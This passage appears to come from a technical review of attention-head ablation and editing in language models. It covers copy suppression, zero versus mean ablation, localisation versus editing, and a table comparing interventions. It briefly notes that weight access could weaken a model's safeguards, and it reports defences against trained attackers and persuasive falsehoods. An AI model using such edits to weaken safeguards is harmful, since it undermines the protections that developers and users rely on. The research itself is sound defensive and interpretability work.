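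Steering may meet similar resistance. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, even in unedited models. When they changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They suggest this helps explain why steering often has to be very strong to work. It could be one reason Farahani and colleagues had to multiply their vector by 30 to restore stored answers, although they did not test this.

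### Heads that hold copying back

Removing an attention head can increase the behaviour a developer wants to reduce. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small whose main function is to prevent naive copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". Without the head, "love" would have a higher logit.

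McDougall and colleagues studied an attention head that performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the probability of a word that other heads are copying. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. Copy suppression also causes some self-repair. When the copying heads are removed, the suppressing head has less to suppress, which partly offsets their loss. In a name-prediction task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

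When a sequence of random tokens repeats, the same head lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote. Both kinds of head attend to the same place, so a test that measures only attention can't distinguish them. Yin and Steinhardt, Crosbie and Shutova, and Doan and colleagues all used tests of this kind, so their lists of induction heads may include some that suppress copying. This might be why unwanted repetition rose again when Doan and colleagues removed more than 3% of heads, but checking would require measuring what each head writes as well as where it attends.

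The problem may be smaller in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that suppressing heads lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest Pythia model but only 0.2 in the largest.

### Inputs that later layers never met

Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation also removes the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt. This constant part can matter even though it carries no information about the prompt. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers were trained with that 100 present, so removing it can ruin the output and make an uninformative head look essential.

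*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value. Suppose that, on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 5, which is 1 away from each. Setting the neuron to zero is meant to delete the information, but it moves the neuron 5 below neutral and gives later layers a "true" signal five times as strong as usual.

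Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing disturbed the final rescaling more than other methods did. Zeroing one head they examined could even raise the right answer's logit when the head had been supporting that answer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more parts under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

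The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a few heads have a large effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five Llama-3.1-8B heads selected for their importance to school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% after removing five random heads.

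Mean ablation can mislead in the other direction by leaving in place what it was supposed to remove. If every prompt used to compute the average demonstrates the antonym task, the average output of a function vector head will still encode that task. Todd and colleagues used averages like this to restore a task, so a developer trying to block one should average over varied prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) prefers zero ablation for testing whether a model needs certain heads at all, but acknowledges that the result doesn't precisely measure what they do.

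Some failures are coding errors. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes one that is easy to make, in which the edit zeroes part of the attention block's output after the model has mixed the heads together. This removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

Damage can also appear suddenly as more heads are removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Doan and colleagues found that removing the top induction head barely affected the recognition of letter patterns, but removing three cut it by about 75 percentage points. Removing more sometimes produced broken text. The decline was smoother in Qwen2.5-7B, so the number of heads that can be removed safely may differ between models.

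### Does finding a function show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. Add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as the name of a city, so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
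2. Restore the original activations in a few feed-forward layers at a time, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Layers that restore more of it seem to carry the fact.
3. Separately, rewrite the weights of one feed-forward layer to make the model give a false answer.
4. Check whether the rewrite works better in the layers that seemed to carry the fact.

The results of step 2 barely helped predict how well the rewrites worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding those results raised this to only 94.8%. There was little variation to explain, because rewriting worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, the results of step 2 still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer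 can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream.

A head's attention can predict what a model will do without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 59 small models with heads that detect a sentence's main auxiliary verb. On average, removing these heads had almost no effect on how the models handled unfamiliar kinds of sentence. In a separate task, a type of attention that predicted one way of generalising actually worked against it.

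The best reply to the warning from Hase and colleagues is that many head studies choose heads by testing the edit they intend to use. Niu and colleagues chose which heads to switch off by testing the effect of switching them off, and Li and colleagues chose heads for JuICE by amplifying and suppressing each one. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, located facts by restoring activations but edited them by rewriting weights, and they studied only feed-forward layers. Their warning applies more directly to induction and retrieval scores, which measure what a head attends to or copies.

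Editing heads chosen for their effect on one task may also change how the model behaves on others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found that five heads in GPT-2 small chosen for a copying task had much larger effects on new examples than matched random heads, but it found no reliable evidence that these effects were specific to copying. Random heads are also a weak comparison, since removing most of them does little. A stronger test is to compare the chosen heads with others that have similar scores or a known role in a related task, as Yin and Steinhardt did by protecting function vector heads.

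### What an operator needs

Most of these edits require access to a model's weights or internal activations. A company that uses a commercial model through an online service usually lacks this access, so only the provider could make the edits. Someone with this access could also weaken the model's safeguards.

Attention masks and gates also need someone to label the text in advance, and Farahani and colleagues' steering vector needs the false words marked.

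The methods also depend on ordinary attention. Some recurrent models instead compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, so they have no separate weight on each earlier token to mask. None of the experiments described here used such models, and head edits may not work on them.

Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Only a few, including those on function vectors, DeCoRe and the learned gates, used models as large as 70 billion. None edited the heads of a leading commercial model.

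An operator may also need to repeat the tests after compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, because an edit tuned on the full-precision version might then be too strong or too weak. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of selected retrieval heads at lower precision, which reduced the heads' direct support for the right name. In the smallest Pythia model, 55% of that loss showed up in the output, compared with 91% in the largest.

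### The main interventions compared

In the table, a gain is a change in the intended direction, such as less copying. The gain and loss in a row often come from different models or tests, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Edit | Heads touched | Largest gain | Largest measured loss or failure | What must be known first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads | 1–3% | Recognition of a letter pattern: 91% to 52%, near chance | All the benefit of examples in sentiment analysis | Which heads have the highest induction scores |
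| Adding a function vector | Outputs of about 2% | Accuracy without examples: 8% to 84% | Some models got worse | Examples of the task |
| Removing retrieval heads | 8–10% | Recall of a hidden passphrase: 100% to 0% | Multi-step questions: 70% to 23% | Which heads copy from long prompts |
| PH3, favouring memory | Usually 5% | Answers from memory: 50% to 94% | Questions on book authors: 73% to 33% | Which source to trust |
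| JuICE, favouring memory | 10 or 20 heads | Accuracy against a persuasive falsehood: 0.2% to 73% | About 13 points when the wording changed | Which source to trust |
| Setting one direction | None directly | Both answers right in 83% of pairs | 0% in a base model without examples | Which source to trust |
| Removing entrainment heads | 4–8% | Rise in a distracting word's logit: 4.24 to 0.14 | Questions on constellations: 86% to 42% | The kinds of fact involved |
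| Masking intrusion heads | About 1% | 34 points on questions with irrelevant paragraphs | 9 points when the "irrelevant" text was useful | Where the context is |
| RetMask training | About 4% zeroed in the damaged copy | 2.3 points on long-context tests | 4 points in mathematics | Which heads are retrieval heads |
| Learned gates | All | Success of the strongest trained attacker: 99% to 1% | Agent tasks completed: 58% to 42% | The source of every token |
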